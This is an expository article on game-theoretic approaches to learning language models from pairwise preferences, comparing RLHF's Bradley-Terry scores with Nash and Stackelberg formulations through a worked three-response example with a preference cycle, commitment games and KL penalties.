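# Stackelberg and Nash Equilibria in Learning from Pairwise Preferences

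## Pairwise preferences, policies and the two kinds of equilibrium

Learning from pairwise preferences means training a language model on annotators' choices between two responses to the same prompt, so that it produces more of what annotators pick. The usual method converts the choices into a score for each response and trains the model to score highly. A newer family of methods skips the score and treats training as a game between two players, typically two language models whose responses compete for the annotator's choice.

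If the players in a game choose at the same time, the standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. If one player commits first and the other responds, it is the Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm moves before its rivals. The same annotators' preferences can yield different models under the two equilibria, as a small example shows.

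### Annotators and majorities

For a given prompt, the preference function p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y′. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, require that p(y ≻ y′) and p(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1, so the value of any response against itself is one half. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a given prompt. A language model is a policy in this sense. Each user gets one realised response, a single draw from those probabilities, so the model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions.

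Averaging extends the preference function from responses to policies. Draw one response from a policy π and one from a policy π′, and show both to a random annotator. The win rate of π against π′ is the probability that the annotator picks the response from π:

p(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) p(y ≻ y′), summed over all pairs of responses (y, y′).

Where there are many prompts, one averages over those too.

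Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and 40 per cent of annotators rank them A, B, C from best to worst, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. These shares determine the preference function. The 40 and 25 per cent groups prefer A to B, so p(A ≻ B) = 0.65. The 40 and 35 per cent groups prefer B to C, so p(B ≻ C) = 0.75, and the 35 and 25 per cent groups prefer C to A, so p(C ≻ A) = 0.60. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) compares training methods on a population of this kind, with the shares left as unknowns.

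| Share of annotators who prefer the response on the left | to A | to B | to C | Sum over its two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Win rates between policies can be computed from the table. A policy that gives A and B half the time each has a win rate of 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.575 against a policy that always gives C, even though C beats A.

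A majority prefers y to y′ when p(y ≻ y′) is above one half. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other one, and a Condorcet loser is a response that loses by majority to every other one. The example has neither, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which makes a preference cycle. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. The share of annotators who prefer C to A is 1 minus the share of the first group, and the other two comparisons work the same way, so the cycle remains as long as every group is below half.

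It is harder to say how common such cycles are in practice. Developers often use language models instead of human annotators as judges, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, tested such judges for cycles. The violation rates were 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5, all models from 2024 or 2025. These cycles occur in a single judge's choices, whereas the cycle in the example comes from pooling three groups. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may switch between several coherent orderings when it chooses repeatedly, so pooling its choices can produce a cycle in the same way. Most triples of answers were still free of cycles, and the rates do not show how often a human population's preferences form cycles on real prompts.

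### RLHF: one score per response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the whole table with one number per response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A developer first trains the model to imitate good answers. Annotators then compare pairs of responses. If a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment, for example, the annotators will presumably choose a courteous draft over the advice to "just say you were busy". A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any response. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards responses with high scores.

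The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y has a score r(y) and that

p(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. The formula follows if an annotator perceives each score with a random error from a particular distribution and picks whichever response seems better. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

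Scores put the responses in a single order, so they cannot reproduce the majorities in the example, which would require A to score above B, B above C, and C above A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes what the fitted scores do preserve. With unlimited data, comparisons between responses drawn independently from one distribution, and no restriction on the score each response can have, the fitted scores rank the responses by their average win rate against that distribution, which voting theorists call the Borda score. This follows because, at the best fit, a small change in any one score no longer improves the likelihood, which happens exactly when the response's average win rate under the model equals its actual average win rate. Under the model, a response's average win rate rises with its score, so a response with a higher actual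 average must have a higher score.

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, B comes first: its win rates sum to 1.10, against 1.05 for A and 0.85 for C. With C's score set at 0, the best fit gives A a score of about 0.27 and B about 0.34. These scores imply that A beats B 48 per cent of the time, but 65 per cent of the annotators actually prefer A. There is still a case for this result, because B is the first or second choice of 75 per cent of the annotators, a larger share than A or C has. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over victory in any particular contest.

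The result's dependence on the choice of comparisons is harder to defend. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings agree when every pair is compared equally often, but may differ otherwise. Pásztor and colleagues take the extreme case in which the data omit one pair. The two remaining comparisons among three responses cannot conflict, so the scores can match both exactly, and the response at the top of whatever chain remains ranks first.

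| Pairs in the data | Fitted scores, lowest set at 0 | First place |
|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | B 0.34, A 0.27, C 0 | B |
| A–B and B–C | A 1.72, B 1.10, C 0 | A |
| B–C and C–A | B 1.50, C 0.41, A 0 | B |
| C–A and A–B | C 1.02, A 0.62, B 0 | C |

Any of the three responses can win, with the same annotators holding the same opinions. C comes last on the full data and first if nobody happens to compare B with C. Munos and colleagues conclude that it is better to learn the preference function itself, with a model that takes both responses as input and estimates p(y ≻ y′) directly. Its estimate for one pair does not depend, at least with plentiful data, on how often the other pairs turned up. (For a pair that no annotator ever saw it is still a guess.)

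RLHF has one more ingredient, which restrains the policy from chasing the score too far. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a cost for moving a policy's probabilities away from those of a fixed reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. With a penalty of strength τ, RLHF chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

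The solution is π(y) proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ). If the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and the scores are those fitted on all three pairs, then at τ = 0.1 the trained policy gives B about 65 per cent of the time, A 33 per cent and C 2 per cent. At τ = 0.01 it gives B 99.9 per cent of the time, even though B's score is only 0.07 points higher than A's, a lead smaller than the effect of dropping a pair from the data.

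### Best responses and equilibria

A method that keeps the whole preference function cannot simply choose the response that beats all the others, because in the example every response loses to some other. Game theory provides an alternative. Let player 1 choose a policy π₁ and player 2 a policy π₂, with payoffs u₁(π₁, π₂) and u₂(π₁, π₂). The natural payoff here is the win rate.

A best response is the choice that does best for a player given what the other player does. For player 2,

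BR₂(π₁) = the π₂ that maximises u₂(π₁, π₂),

and BR₁(π₂) is the same thing for player 1. In the example the best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A. A best response never needs randomness, for a reason that Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives: with the other player's policy held fixed, the payoff from a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs from its single responses, so one may as well put all the weight on the best of them.

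A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each player is already best-responding to the other:

π₁ ∈ BR₁(π₂) and π₂ ∈ BR₂(π₁).

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No pair of single responses in the example qualifies, because one player could always do better by switching to another response in the cycle. Any equilibrium in the example must therefore involve randomising, and Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players can randomise.

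A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment given that the follower will best-respond to it, together with that response:

π₁ maximises u₁(π₁, BR₂(π₁)), and π₂ = BR₂(π₁).

At a Nash equilibrium, player 1 evaluates a change of policy assuming that π₂ stays fixed, whereas a Stackelberg leader knows that π₂ will change in response. The payoffs can be the same in both games. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) construct their "leadership game" from an ordinary game with the same payoffs by letting one player commit and having the other always choose a best reply. If the follower has several best replies, the Stackelberg definition must also specify which one the follower picks.

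To commit, the leader must be unable to reverse its choice, and the follower must see that choice before moving, as Conitzer (2016) insists in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. When the choice is a policy, the follower might see the leader's probabilities or only the response sampled from them, and these are different games.

It also matters how far the players' interests conflict. A game is constant-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss:

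u₁(π₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, π₂) = c for every pair of choices.

In a general-sum game, the sum of the players' payoffs can vary with their choices. Two policies competing for an annotator's choice play a constant-sum game, because their win rates add up to 1. Subtracting one half from each payoff makes the total zero and doesn't change either player's best response, so writers use "constant-sum" and "zero-sum" almost interchangeably. The game can remain constant-sum with KL penalties. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each player's payoff subtracts its own penalty and adds the other's, so the payoffs still sum to 1.

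The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a general-sum game. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, even though both would do better by cooperating. This can't happen in a constant-sum game, where no outcome is worse for both players than another. General-sum games arise in preference learning when the players have different tasks. For example, a developer may train an evaluator to give accurate scores and a policy to get high ones, and those aims conflict only in some cases.

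With evenly sampled comparisons and no KL penalty, RLHF selects B. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) solves the simultaneous game between two policies, and its solution mixes all three responses. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), the follower sees the leader's realised response, and the leader gives A.

### The trainer controls both players

In most methods for training on preferences, the trainer controls both players, whereas the firms in an economics textbook have interests of their own. Munos and colleagues construct the opponent from the policy being trained, either by blending it with the initial model or by averaging its past versions. Pásztor and colleagues can use a single model for both players and distinguish them by the prompt. The leader receives the user's request, and the follower receives the request, the leader's answer and an instruction to improve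 on it. The trainer also defines the payoffs, decides who moves first, and may discard either player when training ends.

So a player's payoff is a poor measure of whether training has gone well. Suppose the leader gives A and the follower answers with C, so that the leader's payoff is 0.40 and the follower's is 0.60. The leader has lost, but no person is worse off for it, and a user who receives the follower's response gets the one that 60 per cent of annotators prefer. If the product shows users only the leader's response, the follower's 0.60 benefits nobody. Training has to be judged by something outside the game, such as which responses users receive and how much those responses help them.

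Pairwise choices do not fully determine that either, because they record which response an annotator prefers but not by how much. One candidate for an outside standard is utilitarian welfare, the benefit of a response averaged over all annotators. Halpern and colleagues explain that, except in a special case, win rates alone cannot identify the response that maximises it. In the running example, if every annotator values a first choice at nearly 1 and the other two responses at nearly 0, the average benefit is about 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C, so A is best. If everyone's second choice is instead worth 0.9, the averages are roughly 0.63, 0.71 and 0.57, so B is best. If only the 25 per cent who rank C first care much about the outcome, C is best. All three populations produce the same table of preferences. Halpern and colleagues therefore also use a worst-case measure called distortion.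 It is the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit of the policy in question, calculated for whichever population consistent with the observed win rates makes that ratio largest.

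## When committing first helps, hurts or changes nothing

When a trainer chooses which player moves first, the effect depends on how far the players' interests conflict and on whether the follower sees the leader's probabilities or the move drawn from them. Game theorists worked this out with firms, security patrols and small payoff tables in mind, but their arguments rely only on the payoffs and the order of play, so they also apply to policies.

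### Committing to a mixture in a general-sum game

In the following game, the leader chooses up or down and the follower chooses left or right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader plays up, because up earns it 1 more than down whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to up is left, so the only Nash equilibrium is up and left, and the leader gets 2. The leader would much prefer the follower to choose right, but the follower has no reason to do so unless it expects the leader to play down.

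Suppose the leader can commit to down. The follower then chooses right, and the leader gets 3. The leader loses 1 by playing its worse move but gains 2 because the follower switches to right. The follower still gets 1.

The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. If it plays up with probability p, the follower's expected payoff is p from left and 1 − p from right, so the follower chooses right as long as p is below 1/2. The leader's expected payoff is then 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, so it wants p as high as possible while the follower still chooses right. At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower chooses right but 1.5 if it chooses left. If the follower chooses right, the leader gains half a point over playing down for certain, while the follower's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5.

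Committing to Down, a deterministic policy, raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, which is two thirds of the gain from 2 to 3.5. Garrido-Merchán works through the same payoffs but overstates the result, concluding that a leader who can use only deterministic policies captures none of the gain.

If r is the probability that the follower chooses right, the leader's payoff in this game is 1 + p + 2r. In the simultaneous game, the leader takes r as fixed, so the best p is 1.

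Committing first helps the leader in this example. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that it never hurts in two-player games with finitely many moves, provided the leader can commit to a mixed strategy and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. In any Nash equilibrium (π₁, π₂), π₂ is a best response to π₁. If the leader commits to π₁, the follower will therefore choose either π₂ or another best response that is at least as good for the leader. The leader then gets at least its Nash payoff, and its best commitment is at least as good as π₁.

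Their theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a shared random device privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by disobeying. For each move the device recommends to the follower, the leader's moves have some conditional distribution, and the recommended move is a best response to it. The leader can commit to whichever of these distributions gives it the highest expected payoff, and so do at least as well as it does on average with the device.

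The result is weaker if the follower doesn't break ties in the leader's favour. For example, suppose the follower gets the same payoff whatever happens, while the leader gets 2 if the follower chooses right and 0 if it chooses left. Every choice is then a best response for the follower, so the leader may get anything from 0 to 2, with or without commitment. A leader who commits and gets 0 has done worse than in some Nash equilibria. The theorem therefore compares the ends of the two payoff ranges. The leader's lowest equilibrium payoff with commitment is at least its lowest Nash payoff, and its highest with commitment is at least its highest Nash payoff. Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more players.

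Even when committing first cannot hurt the leader, it may not help. In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower defects whatever the leader has committed to, so the leader can do no better than defect as well. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, outside degenerate games, if the leader's best commitment is a single move, that move and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, some other move would give the leader a higher payoff against the same response, and the leader could improve on the supposedly best commitment by shifting a little probability to that move without changing what the follower does. The best commitment can therefore beat every Nash equilibrium only if it is a mixture of moves. In the two-by-two game, committing to down alone beats the Nash equilibrium, but mixing in some probability of up does better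 still.

### Finding the best commitment, and how much it can be worth

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the leader's best mixture in a two-player game. For each of the follower's moves, they find the mixture that gives the leader the highest payoff among those to which that move is a best response. They then choose the mixture with the highest payoff overall. In the two-by-two game, left is a best response when p is at least 1/2, and the leader's payoff of 1 + p is highest at p = 1, where it is 2. Right is a best response when p is at most 1/2, and the leader's payoff of 3 + p is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 3.5. Since 3.5 is larger than 2, the leader commits to the even mix.

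The method runs one search for each of the follower's moves, and each search is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. It assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. If the leader knows only that the follower is one of several types, the problem becomes NP-hard, and *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) shows that in many cases even finding a good approximation is computationally intractable.

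The gain from committing first can come arbitrarily close to the full range of the payoffs. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) measures the gain by dividing the leader's payoff with commitment by its payoff without. In the two-by-two game, this ratio is 1.5 when the leader commits to a single move and 1.75 when it commits to a mixture. Letchford's thesis has a game of the same shape in which the ratio can grow without limit. In one version, the leader gets 0.01 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.99 after committing to its dominated move, a ratio of 99.

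Ratios are not a very good guide here because they depend on where the payoff scale starts. Subtracting 1 from all the leader's payoffs in the two-by-two game changes nobody's choices but raises the ratios from 1.5 and 1.75 to 2 and 2.5. The difference between the payoffs is more informative. In Letchford's example it is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gain is very large. If the payoff of 0.99 were 0.02 instead, the leader could earn only 0.02 by committing to a single move but about 0.51 by committing to a mixture that barely favours that move.

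Another of Letchford's examples is stranger because the leader hardly changes its behaviour. The leader is a defender who guards one of two targets, and the follower is an attacker who strikes one. The attacker gets 1 for hitting an unguarded target and 0 for hitting a guarded one. If the attacker strikes target 1, the defender gets 0.01 if it was guarding that target and 0 if it wasn't. If the attacker strikes target 2, the defender gets 1 if it was guarding that target and 0.5 if it wasn't.

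At the Nash equilibrium, the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker strikes target 1 about 98 per cent of the time, the only frequency at which the defender is willing to split its effort evenly, and the defender gets about 0.02. If the defender instead commits to guarding target 1 just one percentage point more often, or 51 per cent of the time, the attacker strictly prefers target 2 and the defender gets about 0.75.

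In some classes of games, the structure does limit the gain from committing first. Letchford considers n drivers on a road network where the cost of each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. If all the other drivers use every road on the leader's cheapest route, that route costs the leader n times as much as it would if the leader drove it alone. This is the worst case, so commitment can cut the leader's cost by at most a factor of n.

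### Constant-sum games in which the follower sees only the probabilities

All these gains come from steering the follower towards a response that the leader likes better. In a constant-sum game the leader has nowhere to steer it, because the follower's best response is always the response that is worst for the leader. Ties don't matter either. If two responses are equally good for the follower, they are equally bad for the leader. The leader's payoff from its best commitment is therefore

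max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂).

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite constant-sum game whose players can randomise, one may swap the order of the two operations:

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = v.

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game. On the left side, player 1 commits and player 2 responds. The order is reversed on the right side, but player 1 gets v either way.

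Player 1 gets the same payoff in simultaneous play. At a Nash equilibrium (π₁, π₂), π₂ gives π₁ its lowest possible payoff, so player 1 gets no more than the left-hand side. π₁ also gets the highest possible payoff against π₂, so player 1 gets no less than the right-hand side. The two sides are equal, so player 1 gets v, and π₁ guarantees v against every opponent. Conversely, any strategy that guarantees player 1 v forms a Nash equilibrium with any strategy of player 2 that limits player 1 to v. The leader's best commitments are therefore exactly the strategies that player 1 could use in a Nash equilibrium.

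Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the theorem. Count a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If the leader commits to playing rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, the follower always plays paper, and the leader averages 0.45. Committing to one third each, which is also the Nash strategy, guarantees the leader an average of 0.5. For the same reason, a policy that competes with another for an annotator's choice loses nothing by going first if its rival sees only its probabilities.

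The equivalence holds for the leader's strategy and both players' payoffs, but not for the follower's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the leader plays each move a third of the time, every response is a best response. Always playing rock is therefore optimal for the follower in the Stackelberg game, but in the simultaneous game the other player could exploit it by switching to paper. The follower's strategy may be unsafe to use elsewhere against opponents who can adapt to it.

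The theorem also does not establish whether a learning procedure will reach the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which one player controls a number x, the other controls a number y, and their payoffs are xy and −xy. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, whether or not one player leads. Both numbers start at 0.5, a distance of 0.71 from the equilibrium, and each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff. The point (x, y) circles the equilibrium and drifts outwards, and after fifty steps the distance is 0.91. If the first player instead leads by anticipating the second's next step, the distance falls to 0.50 over the same number of steps.

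### Constant-sum games in which the follower sees the move

If the follower in rock-paper-scissors sees the leader's hand before choosing its own, it wins every time and the leader's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.

The leader cannot protect itself by randomising. Whatever move y it draws, the follower chooses the response that is worst for the leader against that particular move. A mixture π₁ earns

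Σ π₁(y) · min over y′ of u₁(y, y′), summed over the leader's moves y,

which is an average of worst cases. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the leader may as well always play the move with the best worst case. That payoff is never above v, because a single move is one of the mixtures that the leader could have chosen when only its probabilities were visible. It equals v only if some single move guarantees v without any help from the others. No hand in rock-paper-scissors does.

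The leader's average payoff falls linearly as the follower gets better at identifying the leader's hand. Suppose the follower identifies the hand correctly with probability q and otherwise mistakes it for one of the other two at random. By symmetry, the leader's best plan is still to play each hand a third of the time, and the follower does best to beat whatever hand it thinks it sees. The leader then averages 0.75(1 − q), which is 0.5 when the follower is only guessing (q = 1/3), 0.3 when it is right 60 per cent of the time and 0.075 when it is right 90 per cent of the time.

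In a general-sum game, by contrast, the leader may benefit from having its move seen. If the follower in the two-by-two game sees whether the leader has played up or down, the leader earns 2 from up and 3 from down, so it plays down and does better than its Nash payoff of 2. But it loses the extra half point from mixing, because the follower would answer each up with left and an even mix would earn only 2.5.

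| Leader's best payoff if the follower sees | nothing | the probabilities | the realised move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two game | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

### How well the follower must see

The figures in the table assume that the follower sees the leader's move perfectly or not at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first-mover advantage, though economists had long treated a little noise as harmless.

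The two-by-two game shows why. Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is accurate 99 per cent of the time, and the leader is certain to play down. A follower who understands this will treat any report of up as a mistake and still choose right. The leader can then switch to up and get 4, so playing down for certain is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is up and left, which gives the leader 2, the same as if the follower saw nothing.

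Bagwell's result depends on the players not randomising. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the two-by-two game, the leader plays down 99 per cent of the time and up 1 per cent. A report of up is then as likely to be true as mistaken, so the follower is indifferent and can respond by choosing right 49 per cent of the time. After a report of down, it always chooses right. The leader earns about 2.99 from either move, so it has no reason to change, and this payoff approaches 3 as the noise shrinks. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found something similar for larger games. Barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise persists when a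 little noise is added.

Even when a good equilibrium exists, learners have to find it. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000) applied a wide variety of evolutionary and learning dynamics to Bagwell's example, and these often selected the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage. This supports Bagwell's argument for players that learn by training.

A cost of observing the leader can undermine commitment just as noise can. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, including the textbook one in which firms choose quantities, even a small cost returns payoffs to what they would be if nobody could observe the leader. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to look, and if the follower doesn't look, the leader's commitment can't influence the follower's choice. The two-by-two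 game is a partial exception. If looking costs the follower a small amount c, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays up with probability c, the follower looks half the time, and the leader still earns 3.

A trainer that runs both players can avoid both problems by copying the leader's response into the follower's input, which is exact and adds almost no computation. The leader's probabilities are harder to convey than a single response. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that the Stackelberg model is usually justified in security games because an attacker can watch the defender many times and learn the distribution before acting. If the attacker can't watch, Nash is arguably the more natural solution. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) objects that the Stackelberg solution assumes the follower learns the mixture exactly.

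A follower that sees only a sample of the leader's moves will sometimes misjudge the mixture. Suppose it watches 101 moves in the two-by-two game and responds to whichever came up more often. Against an even mix, it chooses left half the time, and the leader averages 2.5 instead of 3.5. The leader does better by choosing up less than half the time. At 40 per cent, the follower is wrong in only about 2 per cent of samples, and the leader averages about 3.36.

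### Credibility, ties and imperfect followers

The follower must also believe that the leader will stick to its commitment. Once the follower has chosen right, a leader who is free to move again will switch to up and get 4. A follower who foresees this chooses left, which returns both players to the Nash equilibrium. Commitment to a mixture is harder to verify, because a leader could announce an even mix and then play up, and one observed move would not reveal the deviation. For trained systems, Garrido-Merchán's examples of credible commitment are frozen weights and a reward model that nobody can alter. A developer who fixes a reward model before training a policy on it commits in this sense.

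Ties matter because the leader's best commitment often leaves the follower indifferent between responses. A Stackelberg equilibrium is called strong if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and weak if it breaks them against the leader. In the two-by-two game, the leader can avoid relying on a favourable tie-break by playing up 49 per cent of the time, for a payoff of 3.49, or 49.9 per cent, for 3.499. Under the weak convention the leader has no best commitment, because it can always find a slightly better one, but it loses almost nothing.

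A follower who responds imperfectly is a bigger risk to the leader. At p = 0.49 the follower gains only 0.02 by choosing right over left, while its choice is worth 2 to the leader. The closer the leader gets to the tie, the more its payoff depends on the follower acting on a very small gain.

A KL penalty produces this kind of follower. With a penalty of strength 0.2 and a reference policy that plays left and right equally often, the follower chooses right with probability

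r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2p)/0.2)).

The follower's response is now smooth and unique, so ties disappear. The leader's best commitment falls from p = 0.5 to about 0.21, and the leader's payoff falls from 3.5 to about 3.11. This is still well above the 2.01 the leader would get against the same follower in the simultaneous game.

The follower may also be a model in the middle of its own training. The leader's payoff is 1 + p + 2r, so it changes with p at the rate 1 + 2(dr/dp). The 1 is the direct gain from playing up more often, and the negative term 2(dr/dp) is the loss from the follower's reaction. A learner that follows only the direct gain raises p until it always plays up, and ends at the simultaneous solution. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats the relative speed of the two learners as part of the game's definition. The leader can take the follower's reaction into account if the follower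 trains to convergence after each of the leader's updates, but if both update at the same rate, they are playing the simultaneous game.

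## The simultaneous game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, is a constant-sum game in which both players are language models. Munos and colleagues begin with a preference model, which estimates p(y ≻ y′) directly. One way to build it is to prompt a language model to pick the better of two answers and then fine-tune it on human comparisons. The trainer then looks for

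π* = the π that maximises [min over π′ of p(π ≻ π′)].

The quantity in brackets is the policy's guaranteed win rate, which is its lowest win rate against any opponent. A policy that always gives B, as RLHF does in the running example, has a guaranteed win rate of 0.35, because the opponent can always give A.

The highest win rate a policy can guarantee against any opponent is one half. No policy can guarantee more, because it wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. Both players choose from the same responses, so the highest win rate each can guarantee is the same number v. By the minimax theorem, the two guarantees add up to 1, so v is one half. If both players use such a policy π*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

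The formula for π* already has a leader and a follower, since one policy commits and an opponent that sees its probabilities picks the reply that is worst for it. Letting one policy commit first therefore changes nothing, as long as the other sees only its probabilities. A "Stackelberg" method of that kind would be the same as NLHF.

### Solving the running example

No single response in the example guarantees a win rate of one half, so the equilibrium has to mix. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. C's win rate is 0.10 above one half against A and 0.25 below one half against B. For C to win exactly half the time against the mix, these differences must cancel when weighted by a and b, so 0.10a = 0.25b. Likewise, for A, 0.15b = 0.10c. Since the probabilities sum to 1, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3.

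| Response | Wins against A (drawn 0.5) | Wins against B (drawn 0.2) | Wins against C (drawn 0.3) | Win rate against the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.250 | 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.130 | 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.120 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.100 | 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.300 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.050 | 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.150 | 0.500 |

Every response wins half the time, so every mixture of responses does too, and an opponent gains nothing from knowing the probabilities.

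Pásztor and colleagues give the solution for any shares below one half. If α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of the groups that rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the equilibrium gives A with probability 1 − 2α₃, B with probability 1 − 2α₁ and C with probability 1 − 2α₂. The larger the group that ranks a response second, the lower that response's probability. This is why B, which RLHF selects for its broad support, gets the smallest probability. The probabilities also do not follow first choices: B is the first choice of 35 per cent of annotators and appears 20 per cent of the time, while C is the first choice of 25 per cent and appears 30 per cent of the time.

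### The KL penalties

In practice Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, partly because the preference model is likely to be most accurate on the kinds of response that the reference policy π₀ produces. The first player maximises, and the second minimises,

p(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, π₀) + τ KL(π′, π₀),

where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)). The game is still symmetric, so its value is still one half. Each player's payoff is now a concave function of its own policy, and a more general form of the minimax theorem ensures that an equilibrium exists.

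With the opponent held fixed, each player faces the RLHF problem, except that a response's score is its win rate against the opponent. The solution therefore has the same form as before. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, which gives

π*(y) proportional to π₀(y) exp(p(y ≻ π*) / τ).

Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium, in which better responses are more probable but worse ones keep some probability. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) describes it as the fixed point that NLHF algorithms are all designed to reach.

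Only one policy can satisfy the equation. Suppose π and ρ both do. Take logarithms of the two equations, subtract one from the other, multiply by π(y) − ρ(y) and sum over the responses. The left side becomes KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π), and the right side becomes

[p(π ≻ π) − p(π ≻ ρ) − p(ρ ≻ π) + p(ρ ≻ ρ)] / τ = (1/2 − 1 + 1/2) / τ = 0.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π and ρ are the same. Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation in a proof that also covers players with different policies. Without the penalties, the solution may not be unique. For example, if the only two possible responses tie, every mixture of them is an equilibrium.

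Uniqueness also determines the follower's policy. Without penalties, a follower facing the 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 mix could give C every time and do no worse. With penalties, its only best response to π* is π*, so each player's policy is the same in the leader-follower game as in the simultaneous game.

The penalty pulls the mix towards the reference policy. The table shows the equilibrium percentages of A, B and C for two reference policies. The first gives each response a third of the time, and the second gives C 80 per cent of the time and A and B 10 per cent each.

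| Penalty strength τ | Even reference (A, B, C) | Reference that favours C (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34, 34, 32 | 9, 12, 79 |
| 0.1 | 44, 32, 24 | 14, 37, 49 |
| 0.01 | 51, 21, 28 | 46, 25, 29 |
| No penalty | 50, 20, 30 | 50, 20, 30 |

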